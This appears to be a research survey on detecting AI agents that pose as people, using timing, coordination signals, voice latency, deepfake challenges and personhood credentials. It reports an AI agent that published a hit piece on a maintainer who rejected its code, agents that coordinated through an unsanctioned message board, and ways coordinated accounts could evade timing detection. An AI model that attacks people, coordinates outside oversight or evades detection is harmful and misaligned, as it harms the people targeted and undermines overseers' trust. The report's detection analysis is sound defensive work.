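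The four-hour cut-offs suit one agent framework on one site. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) looked for a four-hour rhythm in 220,461 Moltbook comments and found almost none. On a scale from 0 (no clustering around any point in the four-hour cycle) to 1 (perfect clustering), the comments scored 0.03. Individual agents could still post regularly, because agents that start their cycles at different times would cancel one another out. An observer therefore has to measure each account separately, and on a site without a known schedule would have no obvious rhythm to look for.

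### The shutdown as a check

Li had no accounts whose operation was known, so there was no direct way to check the timing labels. Li also scored posts for promotional language, signs of a completed task and exaggerated talk about being an AI, but found no significant association between these scores and the labels. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04, both for this comparison and for one with the Twitter profiles of the agents' owners. Li interprets this as a sign that timing and content capture separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, since a person can write thoughtful posts and an unattended agent can advertise, but the labels still lack independent confirmation.

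Li therefore relied mostly on evidence from an unplanned shutdown. A security breach forced Moltbook offline at the end of January, for about 44 hours by Li's account, and the site reset every agent's login before it came back. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as evidence that human-operated accounts had returned first and that the labels were therefore meaningful.

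However, every agent needed its operator to log it in again. An agent that posted without supervision would return late if its owner had forgotten about it, and quickly if the owner was watching the news about the breach. A quick return shows that someone was paying attention, but not that they were choosing the posts.

The outage itself could also have produced some of the irregularity. Li describes discarding gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the one left by the shutdown. As the third row of the table shows, one 44-hour interruption is enough to put an otherwise perfectly regular agent above 1. Any account that posted both before and after the outage would have such a gap, while the many accounts that joined later would not. Early returners would therefore appear more irregular than everyone else even if people had prompted none of them.

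Some of Li's results conflict. In the first three days or so after the restart, 47.9% of active authors scored as autonomous, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. Li's explanation is that scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and came back before the human operators did. This contradicts the explanation for the first six hours.

The dates are also uncertain. Li gives start and end times that are about 68 hours apart, not 44. Eziz's archive contains an unbroken run of comments that begins 33 hours before Li's restart time, so the six hours Li examined may not have been the first six after the restart. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

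Li may still be right about the famous posts, but we can't tell from the shutdown how many of the 54.8% were under human direction. Estimates also seem to depend heavily on the timing rule used. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two rules to the same sample of Moltbook agents. The first, based on signs such as few overnight posts and long daily silences, flagged 8.8% as potentially human-controlled. The second used a single threshold and labelled 20.1% as human-influenced.

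Even an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals works from instructions that somebody wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how an owner's configuration files specify an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Some owners leave the agent a lot of freedom and others very little, but a steady four-hour rhythm would look the same in both cases.

### Activity without sleep

People have to sleep, so an account that never stops for the night is probably automated or shared. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to a widely used Python library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and the agent published an article attacking him. He didn't know at first whether a person was behind it.

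Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, examined the account's public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours in. This is strong evidence of automation, since one person could hardly keep this up for two and a half days, although several people working in shifts could.

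The activity log is weaker evidence about the article itself. Shambaugh thought the agent had acted autonomously at the time, but also wrote that its operator might have told it to retaliate. In an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said that the article took up only an hour or two of the 59, and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time but not all of it. According to a sequel to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. No one could have learned the operator's motives or instructions from the activity log alone.

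Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but thought the result mostly reflected the habits of people in the United States, because the agent was often replying to them. An agent that answers people tends to be busy when they are awake, and may seem to sleep when they do. Even a real gap at night can occur because the owner switches off the laptop the agent runs on.

Time zones are a further problem when the location of an account's owner is unknown. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* counted midnight to 8 a.m. in New York as overnight. That is 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. in Berlin, so a person there who posted mainly in the morning would seem to post mainly overnight. Looking for the longest daily gap between posts, whenever it occurs, avoids this mistake. But it only works for fairly active accounts, because someone who posts twice a day will leave long gaps whether or not they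 sleep.

### Bursts too fast to type

An agent called eudaemon_0 was among the busiest on early Moltbook. Lewis counted 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven days, or about one comment every two and a half minutes. Forty-eight percent of the gaps between its comments were under five seconds, and 19% were under one second. Two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, arrived less than a millisecond apart. The average typist in the study by Dhakal and colleagues would have needed almost three minutes to type the second one.

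A program must have submitted those comments, but it may have written both beforehand and sent them together, and its owner could still have directed it despite the speed. Lewis notes that eudaemon_0 posted mostly about trust between agents, a subject close to its work building a security tool for its owner. The agent might have picked up the subject from that work, or the owner might have wanted the publicity, and the timing fits either explanation.

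Bursts can also make the coefficient of variation misleading, because rapid activity followed by silence raises it. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still present at the end of their 40-day study. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, with coefficients well above 0.7. Yet their median gaps were all under four minutes, and about 26% of the gaps in the pooled data were shorter than a second. The busiest agent acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

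These figures combine posts and comments, so they aren't directly comparable with Li's. But they show that an account can be highly irregular and still obviously automated. Someone looking only at the coefficient might suspect a person, even though the shortest gaps point to a program.

Comparing the timing of several accounts can provide evidence that one account's timing can't. Li found that four accounts, which wrote about a third of the comments in the first part of the study, often commented on the same posts a median of 12 seconds apart. This suggests that the accounts were coordinated, whether by one operator or several.

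### Agents that hire people

The marketplace where agents pay people to do tasks logs how each job was posted, which gives a rare chance to compare timing with another record. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* covers 303 jobs posted there over about two weeks, 99 through channels meant for programs and 204 through the ordinary web page.

| Gap between consecutive jobs | Program channels | Web page |
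|---|---|---|
| Under one minute | 42% | 17% |
| Under five minutes | 54% | 28% |
| Median | 4 minutes | 34 minutes |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups overlap, so a one-minute limit would miss most of the program-channel jobs and flag a sixth of the web-page jobs. Each gap is also the time between consecutive jobs on the same channel, even if different accounts posted them. Five busy accounts posted 49 of the 99 program-channel jobs, and their habits may explain much of the difference. Some of the web-page jobs may have come from programs, since an agent can operate a browser.

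The median gap between posts ranged from 28 to 112 seconds across those five accounts. The study calls such rates inconsistent with typical manual posting, which is fair for someone writing each job from scratch. But a person pasting prepared text could post one every 28 seconds, so these gaps are much weaker evidence of automation than two long comments posted within a thousandth of a second of each other.

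Other evidence strengthens the case for automation. Each of the five accounts reused near-identical titles, asked workers to send results to a web address that software could read, or both. One set of jobs involved phoning organisations and reporting what they said. Some of the addresses for results began with 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. A worker on another computer couldn't have reached the poster's machine that way, so a program probably inserted the address without anyone checking it.

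Together, this evidence makes it likely that software was posting jobs and collecting the answers. It doesn't show whether an agent had decided it needed a person's help or a person had written a script to hire workers in bulk. The researchers found fraudulent jobs posted through the program channels and attribute them to people who planned the fraud and used software to carry it out at scale. The account most likely to be an agent acting on its own was named "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant. It posted seven software and design jobs with a median gap of 84 seconds, but the researchers couldn't rule out a human operator.

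## Does extra time let an agent deliberate or coordinate?

An AI agent that leaves an email unanswered for an hour may have done nothing in that time, or it may have worked through a longer chain of reasoning, looked something up, paid a person to do something it couldn't, or exchanged messages with other agents. The recipient sees the same delay in every case. We need evidence that each of these activities helps the agent and requires a slow channel, because an agent can do some of them in seconds.

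### Reasoning before answering

A language model writes one token at a time and does a similar amount of computing for each. If it has to answer at once, it must solve the problem while producing the first few tokens. If it first writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought, it does more computing in total, and each step can build on the earlier ones. Developers now train many models to do this automatically, usually in text that the user doesn't see, and often let the user choose how much of it the model does.

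Estimates of how much chain-of-thought reasoning helps depend on what researchers compare it with. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models. With its built-in reasoning turned off, the most accurate model scored 2.7 percentage points higher with chain-of-thought than when asked for only the answer. It scored 16 points higher than when the researchers started the answer for it and cut it off after a few words. The two figures differ because models often write out their reasoning even when told not to. Of 20 earlier comparisons, 16 did not prevent this, so they may have underestimated how much reasoning helps.

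How much reasoning helps also depends on the task. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on nested sentences, of which "The dog the cat chased ran away" is a mild example. For some heavily nested sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions by almost 49 points, though models with reasoning still got only about 60% of the hardest questions right. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), one model did equally well on simple letter tasks with and without reasoning, and another sometimes did better without it.

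Longer reasoning can eventually make answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that prompting models to keep reasoning, with words such as "Wait", first raised their accuracy and then lowered it. The paper recommends having a model make several separate attempts instead. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer of five will be right 68% of the time. The five attempts can run simultaneously, so the model does five times the computing without taking much longer.

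A live chat limits how much a model can reason. At 100 tokens a second, it can write 1,000 tokens in a ten-second pause and 282,000 in 47 minutes, the median time people took to answer an email in the Yahoo study. But few messages need anywhere near that much reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs and found that more reasoning effort helped only some models. The stronger models did a larger share of their reasoning on the hardest puzzles, but didn't reason more overall. An extra minute may therefore help an agent with a difficult question, but several more hours may add nothing.

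### Do better answers seem more human?

An agent that reasons for longer may give itself away by showing too much knowledge. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of their 2025 study, found that judges were more often right when they cited a witness's lack of knowledge as a sign of being human. Westwood's survey agent also knew too much, since it knew more state capitals than most people would. Extra reasoning could make this problem worse, or it could help an agent work out what the person it is imitating wouldn't know.

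Studies of simulated people suggest that models don't reliably use reasoning this way. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested how well three models could reproduce particular individuals' survey answers. Turning on reasoning changed their accuracy by at most two percentage points, although they took 3 to 21 times as long. For one model, reasoning brought the spread of its answers closer to that of real respondents. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found little or no consistent benefit from reasoning when models simulated real users' behaviour. Their reasoning often consisted of generic justifications or shallow guesses about the user.

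An agent's training may matter more than how much time it has to reply. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. When another AI scored the replies, the models learned to get high scores without becoming more human-like. They did improve when they were rewarded for assigning a high probability to what the person actually said. The study also describes a way to reward reasoning that makes the real reply more probable. A model trained this way might use a pause to imitate someone better, whereas one trained to solve mathematics problems might just produce a more careful answer.

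In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) studied more directly how well people recognise AI answers. More than 3,800 people each read a short story about a social situation and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. About half had to pick the AI's answer and the rest the person's.

The scores imply that when people had to pick the AI's answer, they were right about three-quarters of the time with GPT-4 and about two-thirds of the time with GPT-5. When they had to pick the human answer, they were right just over 70% of the time against GPT-4 and about 55% against GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues used only correct answers, so a better understanding of the stories doesn't explain why GPT-5 seemed more human. Its answers were closer to people's in length, but a statistical classifier still told them apart with 92.5% accuracy because of GPT-5's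 punctuation and lack of typing errors.

This comparison is between different models, so it can't isolate the effect of extra reasoning. The 15-minute Turing test that Jones and Bergen added in 2026 can't either. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute games and still chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. But the longer games also gave judges more time to ask questions, and Jones and Bergen didn't vary how long the model could reason before each reply.

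A direct test would use one model at several reasoning settings and deliver every reply after the same delay. The extra reasoning could then affect judges' verdicts only through the text of the replies. None of the studies above did this.

### What correspondence chess shows about outside help

Correspondence chess has long allowed players days to consider a move, which also gives them time to consult a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves. The International Correspondence Chess Federation normally gives each player 50 days for every ten moves. Under its 2026 rules, players must decide their own moves but may first consult any publicly available source, including engines. Players may not discuss a current position with another person, except a teammate in a team event.

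Since January 2026 the rules have also stated explicitly that every rated event must allow computers. Unrated events can still ban them, according to a Czech summary of the decisions, *Hlavni zavery Kongresu ICCF 2025* (2025). The federation's Rules Committee discussed a separate rated division without engines, but ICCF's *REPORT OF THE RULES DIRECTOR* lists this among the ideas that lacked majority support.

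Med Samraoui, then president of ICCF, defended computer use in a 2006 address to FIDE, the international chess federation. He said that using modern tools was ethical, and that a strong player could still add something because computers often didn't clearly show the strongest move. He gave the example of a correspondence grandmaster who had beaten Hydra, a powerful chess machine. Engines have improved enormously since then, so the second argument is weaker today.

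A ban on engines would also be hard to enforce when people play from home over several weeks, though Samraoui didn't give this as a reason. That difficulty can't fully explain why ICCF allows engines, because ICCF bans advice from other people, which is at least as hard to detect.

FIDE takes the opposite approach in its online arena, where it bans all software assistance during a game and monitors players for cheating. In a timed game, the time spent on each move can help detect cheating. A player who takes six seconds both to make an obvious recapture and to find a brilliant sacrifice may be copying an engine's moves.

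In correspondence chess, the same comparison would reveal very little. A player may take two days over an obvious move because of a family wedding, and engines are allowed anyway. ICCF's standard clock counts only whole days, so it deducts no time for a reply within 24 hours, whether the player took one minute or 23 hours.

Outside help also makes it harder to judge a player's own ability from the moves. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a correspondence player, notes that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship three points ahead of the field, at a time when players relied mainly on printed sources. When every opponent can consult the same strong program, a good move is much weaker evidence of the sender's own ability, and the same is true of a well-informed email.

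The comparison has limits. An engine can improve a chess move by an objective standard, but a more accurate email doesn't necessarily seem more human. ICCF players are known to be people and can use engines openly, while an agent posing as a person has to hide what it is. The long time limits are for the human players, since an engine can find a strong move in seconds.

### Hiring a person

An agent that can't do something itself may be able to pay a person to do it. RentAHuman, the marketplace examined in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, opened in February 2026 for this purpose. An agent can search for workers by skill, location and price, or post a job and let workers apply. The worker sends back the result, which the agent's software can collect automatically. The marketplace holds the payment until the job is complete.

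This could help an agent that has posed as a person by email and now has to make a phone call, collect a parcel or photograph a building. A live conversation would usually be over before anyone had accepted the job. By email, the agent could promise a reply the next day and use the time to find someone. Paid CAPTCHA solving also relies on hired people, but the marketplace extends this to tasks in the physical world.

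Hiring a worker is cheap enough for ordinary use. Excluding two joke listings, the 303 jobs in the study offered $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. Workers could do about 92% of the jobs remotely. A few jobs asked someone to stand in for another person, which matters to anyone who checks identity with a single call.

However, it is unclear how reliably an agent could get a job done. The median job attracted 29 applications, but only 37 of the 303 jobs were marked as completed, and the marketplace showed no worker as hired for 35 of those. Another 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. One of the researchers applied for a harmless social media task, did it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The study doesn't report how long jobs took, so we can't say whether a day's delay would normally be enough to get one done.

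It is also hard to tell how many customers were agents, because people can use the channels meant for programs. One account, Clawdia, used such a channel to request an urgent delivery, and the researchers couldn't rule out a human operator. The workers knew even less, because the marketplace labelled almost every poster as human, including those that used the program channels.

The jobs' content was more useful than their timing for finding abuse. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 jobs, only one of them wrongly. The researchers developed the rules after labelling the same jobs by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new jobs.

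### Several accounts acting together

The best evidence of coordination among supposed AI agents comes from four Moltbook accounts. Li found that they wrote 32% of the early comments and that, when they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Nearly all of their comments with usable timestamps appeared on one day, 5 February 2026. At least two of the accounts commented on each of 877 posts, and about three-quarters of those comments were less than a minute apart.

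The paper's abstract calls this "sub-second coordination", but the sub-second gaps appeared later, between successive comments by the same account. They show that a program was posting quickly, which isn't evidence that it was coordinating with another account.

A simple calculation shows why the 12-second gaps are suspicious. If two accounts comment independently at random moments within a period *W* after a post appears, the chance that their comments fall within a time *t* of each other is

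2*t*/*W* − (*t*/*W*)².

The four accounts commented an average of about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If their comments had been spread evenly over the first 24 minutes, a given pair would have fallen within a minute of each other about 8% of the time. The actual figure was 76%.

This rules out coincidence but not a common cause. Two agents that have never communicated may both respond as soon as the site shows them a new post. Li attributes the pattern to one operator running a script that used each account in turn. That would explain the timing well, but the comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, which Li acknowledges fits a single operator less well. There may have been several operators, or one who gave the accounts different instructions.

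Spreading the comments out would make the group harder to detect by timing. If the accounts had commented at random times over three hours, only about 1% of their comments on the same post would have been within a minute of each other. For 877 posts, that is about 10 close pairs, compared with more than 600 at the observed rate, and unrelated accounts on a busy site could easily produce 10.

The choice of posts could still expose them. Suppose a site has 10,000 posts and two accounts each comment on 500. If they choose independently and at random, they should have about 25 posts in common. An overlap of 400 would be far more than chance predicts, even if their comments were hours apart. Real users don't choose at random, because popular posts attract more of them, so a platform would need to compare the overlap with that of ordinary users who have similar interests. Li's four accounts mostly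 commented on posts with few upvotes, so popularity is a less likely explanation for any overlap between them.

A group can also avoid this by sharing fewer targets, but it then loses some of the advantage of working together. The four accounts were often among the first to comment, which probably made them more visible, and they would have lost that advantage by waiting three hours. A group that wants an opinion to seem popular also needs several accounts to express it in the same place, however long they wait between comments.

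Platforms have to search a huge number of pairs to find such groups. The 55,932 agents in Li's data form about 1.56 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly flagged only one unrelated pair in a million would still flag more than 1,500. A result that would be strong evidence if the platform had tested only one pair can therefore be weak evidence when the platform found it by searching every pair. A group that spreads out its activity also forces the platform to rely on weaker signals.

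### Did the delay make coordination possible?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. This shows that agents can coordinate without permission, but not that they needed slow exchanges to do it.

Agents can exchange messages much faster than people can. If each message takes two seconds, two agents can exchange 20 in 40 seconds. A 40-second pause would be unusually long in a live chat but unnoticeable in an email exchange. A delay of several hours would matter more if one of the agents was offline, had to wait for a person, or could post only at set times.

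To show that delay helps agents coordinate, an experimenter would have to give similar groups the same task and vary how long they had before each public reply. The Moltbook data can't provide this comparison, because nobody assigned the accounts different delays or recorded any messages between them. The experiment would also have to control what the agents could arrange beforehand, because agents that have already agreed on a story can keep to it in a live chat without pausing.

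## Do live voice and video make detection easier?

If a slow exchange gives an agent time to reason, look things up or hire someone, the natural remedy is to insist on a phone or video call. Human timing is also harder for a machine to imitate on a call. A machine that types too quickly for a person can wait before replying, but people answer each other so quickly in speech that a machine is more likely to be late.

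### How quickly people take turns

In 2009, Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of natural conversations in ten languages. The average gap between question and answer was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers were slowest, averaging 469.

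To reply this quickly, listeners have to start planning their answer while the other person is still talking. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, people need at least about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal they expect. Finding a word and getting ready to say it takes at least 600, and preparing a whole sentence takes well over a second. A tenant who is asked "Could you move in on the first of June?" can have "yes" ready before hearing the word "June".

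The average gap between turns depends on who is talking and how researchers measure it. Levinson and Torreira's *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* gives averages from 236 to 480 milliseconds for English alone. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average of only 59 milliseconds. But *Expanded transition spaces* notes that in conversations in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, about half of the silences lasted more than 900 milliseconds. Connection delay also makes replies seem slower. If sound takes 300 milliseconds to travel each way, a person who answers after 200 milliseconds will seem to take 800.

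### How voice systems answer

In many voice agents, one program turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program turns the reply into speech. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) allows 150 to 300 milliseconds for noticing that the caller has stopped and recognising the words, about 500 for the language model to begin, and 100 to 200 for the speech. The total is between 0.75 and 1 second.

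It is hard for a voice system to detect when a caller has stopped speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that OpenAI's earlier systems used a small "turn detector" for this. The system cut the caller off if the detector triggered too soon, and the reply felt sluggish if it triggered too late.

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't need a separate detector for turn-taking. OpenAI's GPT-Live, announced in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), decides many times a second whether to talk, listen or pause. It passes harder questions to a larger model and can keep chatting until the answer comes back. A live call therefore doesn't prevent an agent from deliberating, though Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the chat can't cover an arbitrarily long wait.

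Published response times differ widely because researchers start and stop timing at different points. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* stops timing when the model generates its first audio, and uses spoken reasoning puzzles instead of small talk, according to the company's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. *SPEARBench* (2026) timed people as well as models. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used simulated customer-service calls.

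*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) measured the silence on the caller's side. The test used recordings of a haulier haggling over a price, which a program played to GPT-Live and two chained systems.

| Test | Who or what answered | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Live | 0.39 s |
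| | Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s |
| | GPT-Live-1 | 1.24–1.34 s |
| *SPEARBench* | People | 0.74 s |
| | Voice models | 0.96–2.72 s |
| *τ-Voice* | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | 0.90–1.15 s |
| Popoca Moran and colleagues | GPT-Live | 2.44 s |
| | Two chained systems | 2.62 s and 3.09 s |

The fastest commercial model in the table now starts generating speech about as soon as a person would answer, but the caller may still hear a long gap. By its own timestamps, GPT-Live started to answer after 0.8 seconds, close to the figure OpenAI publishes. Most of the rest of the 2.44-second gap was the time the audio took to travel through OpenAI's service and back. Looking something up added about a second in all three systems.

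A call offers many more chances to measure reply delays than email does. Suppose people's gaps before replying on a particular line average 0.7 seconds and an agent's average 1.3 seconds, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. One gap reveals little, but classifying speakers as agents when their average gap over 22 replies exceeds one second would misjudge only about 4% of agents and 4% of people.

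But some people are habitually slower than others. If individuals' averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the same limit would wrongly flag about 19% of people, and that share would not fall below 16% however long the call lasted.

### Interruptions and "mhm"

People also time the small sounds they make while listening. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 voice models could do the same. Four commercial models gave a brief "mhm" or similar signal at the right moment in only 0.2% to 3.8% of cases. Raon-SpeechChat, which was trained specifically to do this, managed 31%. When a request was clear before its last word, the models answered promptly only 8% of the time on average, but they succeeded 61% of the time when a pause for thought was acceptable.

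Someone who tells a long story and never hears an "mhm" might therefore have reason to suspect that the listener is an AI. However, Dong and colleagues didn't test GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 4 Live, and according to OpenAI, GPT-Live can say "mhmm".

Voice systems can also misunderstand these sounds. When the haulier's recording played "uh-huh" or "ok" while the agent was talking, the two chained systems in the test by Popoca Moran and colleagues stopped talking almost every time. In 5 of their 30 calls, they took an "ok" as acceptance and registered a deal. GPT-Live never did so in 15 calls. In *τ-Voice*, OpenAI's model responded to nearly every stray sound, Google's ignored almost a third of the caller's turns, and xAI's often interrupted. These experiments measured the systems' behaviour, so we don't know how often a human caller would have noticed these faults.

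### Turing tests with speech

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran what they call the first Turing test of systems that both listen and reply in speech. Volunteers recorded conversations, typically 20 to 60 seconds long, with nine systems available by 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then 397 people listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgments of whether the second speaker was human. They judged the systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese.

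Slow replies can't explain this result, because Li and colleagues made the gaps between turns similar. They also discarded many of the human conversations in which people interrupted each other, since most of the systems couldn't do that. Raters found the systems close to human in logic and memory but weak in rhythm, emphasis and emotion. The systems rarely said "um" or took an audible breath, and they agreed and apologised too much. Rhythm within a sentence is also a form of timing, and adjusting the gaps between turns doesn't change it.

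Video reveals even more signs that an agent is artificial. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 people joined a video call of at least ten minutes without knowing that the other party was an AI agent with a synthetic face. The agents took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised they were talking to an AI within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. They mentioned unnatural movement (18%) and the voice (16%) most often, and timing much less (6.6%), despite the long delays.

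These figures probably overstate how quickly people noticed. Barrington and colleagues revealed that the caller was an AI before asking the question, and one person who chose "over 5 minutes" wrote that the mouth had given it away "from the very beginning". Every call was with an agent, so the study also can't show how often people would mistake a human caller for an AI. Still, nearly all the volunteers who texted an agent for a week thought it was human, and strange facial movements are a plausible reason for the striking contrast.

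Voices alone are less reliable evidence. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a small study of scam-call recordings, most listeners took six of eight AI clips for human and five of eight human clips for AI. They treated pauses, "um" and stumbles as signs of a human speaker, though the researchers had deliberately added these to AI clips. A much larger study by Müller and Choong of the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC found that people have become more suspicious but no better at detection. Their accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% in 2021 to 64.1% in 2026, according to *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026), a post by ValidSoft, a company that sells voice verification.

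The table compares these listeners with software. For the three detectors that Barrington and colleagues tested, it gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of agents it misses equals the share of people it wrongly flags. The ranges cover two brands of synthetic face.

| Judge | Machines caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners, Müller and Choong | 71% | 36% |
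| Listeners, Li and colleagues | 84% | 30% |
| Classifier trained by Li and colleagues | 97% | 5% |
| Best text detector on video-call transcripts | 77–92% | 8–23% |
| Best audio detector on the same calls | 74–77% | 23–26% |
| Best video detector on the same calls | 67% | 33% |

None of these judges could use the natural gaps between turns. The classifier does best, but if only 1% of callers were agents, most of the callers it flagged would be human. The audio and video detectors do badly partly because their developers built them for recorded fakes, not for live agents.

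### Asking the caller to do something unexpected

*Shaking the Fake* (2024) cites a CNN report about fraudsters who used a synthetic likeness of a company's finance chief in a video conference to persuade an employee to transfer $25 million. To check for such a fake, the person receiving a call can ask the caller to immediately do something unpredictable, rather than look for flaws.

*DF-Captcha* (2022) argues that challenges favour the defender because inventing a new one is easier than building software that can fake the response. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes how this could work on a phone call. The system sets the caller a task, such as humming a particular tune. A program that converts one voice into another in real time is likely to distort an unusual sound, so the system looks for distortion. It also checks that the caller did the task and that the voice stayed the same throughout.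 The response needs to be immediate because a caller who had ten minutes could prepare a fake one.

*Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) proposes a check that requires no action from the caller. The caller's screen displays a distinctive pattern, and software looks for its reflection in the caller's eyes. The evaluation relied mainly on simulations, which are weaker evidence than tests on ordinary calls where the light is poor or the caller wears glasses.

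These checks were designed to catch a person disguised by a synthetic face or voice, which isn't quite the same problem as detecting an AI agent.

| Who chooses the words | Face and voice | Result if the check works |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Their own | Pass |
| A person | Synthetic | Fail |
| An AI agent | Synthetic | Fail |
| An AI agent | A live person's | Pass |

The checks also predate current voice models, which generate all their own sound and may respond to odd requests differently than voice converters do. A high detection rate against older tools wouldn't show how well a check works against an agent running on GPT-Live.

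Even an accurate check protects only the part of the call it covers. *Discussion Paper* (2023) points out that a caller could switch between real and synthetic content after a single check at the start. Victims may also ignore a warning if the caller seems to be an angry boss. The paper suggests verifying where the call comes from, or whether the supposed caller is really on a call at that moment. An employee could do something similar by hanging up and calling the boss's usual number.

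### What a call costs

Insisting on a call doesn't make agents expensive enough to keep them out. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) prices the voice at five cents a minute, so forty ten-minute calls would cost an agent's operator $20 plus the cost of the model behind the voice. The calls would be a greater burden on a landlord, who would need nearly seven hours to speak to all forty applicants.

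Calls are more practical as a second check than as a first one. Five-minute calls to all 2,000 survey respondents would take 167 hours, but calling only the 59 flagged by the detector in the earlier example would take about five hours. Nobody can call the author of every email or forum comment, and a successful call doesn't show who will write the next message from the same account.

Live checks also exclude some people. Someone who stammers, speaks through an interpreter or is using a second language may leave long gaps. A deaf person may be unable to take a voice call, and someone who uses a speech-generating device has a synthetic voice. Others have no camera, a poor connection or no private room. A fair check would need an alternative for these people, but impostors could ask for it too.

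### When a live person relays an AI's words

A job candidate on a video call could have a chatbot listening in and read its answers aloud from the screen, which is the spoken equivalent of copy-typing. The candidate's face and voice are real, so testing them with a challenge would not reveal the chatbot.

Timing is of limited help. A model that writes 100 tokens a second finishes a 100-word answer in under two seconds, while reading it aloud at 150 words a minute takes about 40 seconds. Any extra delay therefore comes before the first sentence, when an honest candidate might also stop to think.

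A candidate's words may be better evidence. The text detector was the most accurate of those that Barrington and colleagues tried, and it would have the same words to examine if a person read a chatbot's answer aloud. But they tested it only on agents, and a candidate who paraphrased would be harder to catch. The interviewer can also interrupt an answer to ask what the last sentence meant. Someone who composed it should usually be able to explain it, while someone reading from a screen may have to wait for the chatbot. A nervous candidate may hesitate just as long, though.

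## What does this mean for verifying personhood?

A job candidate who reads a chatbot's answers aloud is certainly human, but the interviewer still doesn't know who composed the answers. A website that labels an account "verified human" leaves similar questions open, because the label can make any of four claims:

- a person exists behind the account
- that person holds only one account
- the person is present now
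- the person wrote or approved this message

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If an AI agent writes to forty landlords on behalf of someone who is asleep, the account belongs to a real person, who may have no other account, but that person is not present and hasn't seen the messages. A thousand accounts on a ticket seller's site may all belong to one real buyer. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's draft is present and approves the message but didn't write it.

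The table shows what each method supports when it works as intended.

| Method | Person exists | Only one account | Present now | Wrote or approved the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or text puzzle | Barely, since programs solve them | No | Barely | No |
| Typing rhythm | Some evidence | No | Some evidence | Some evidence of composing |
| Live call with an unexpected task | Yes | No | Yes, during the call | No, they may be reading aloud |
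| Personhood credential | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, within a limit | No | No |
| Credential plus a new face check | Yes | Yes, within a limit | Yes | No |
| New face check tied to one action | Yes | No | Yes | Approved, but perhaps didn't write |
| Credential delegated to an agent | Yes | Yes, if the site counts agents per person | No | No, only authorised the agent |
| In-person ceremony | Yes | Yes, for each event | Only at the event | No |

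Timing evidence mostly concerns the last two claims. It can't show that a person has only one account, which is the claim personhood credentials address best.

### How a personhood credential works

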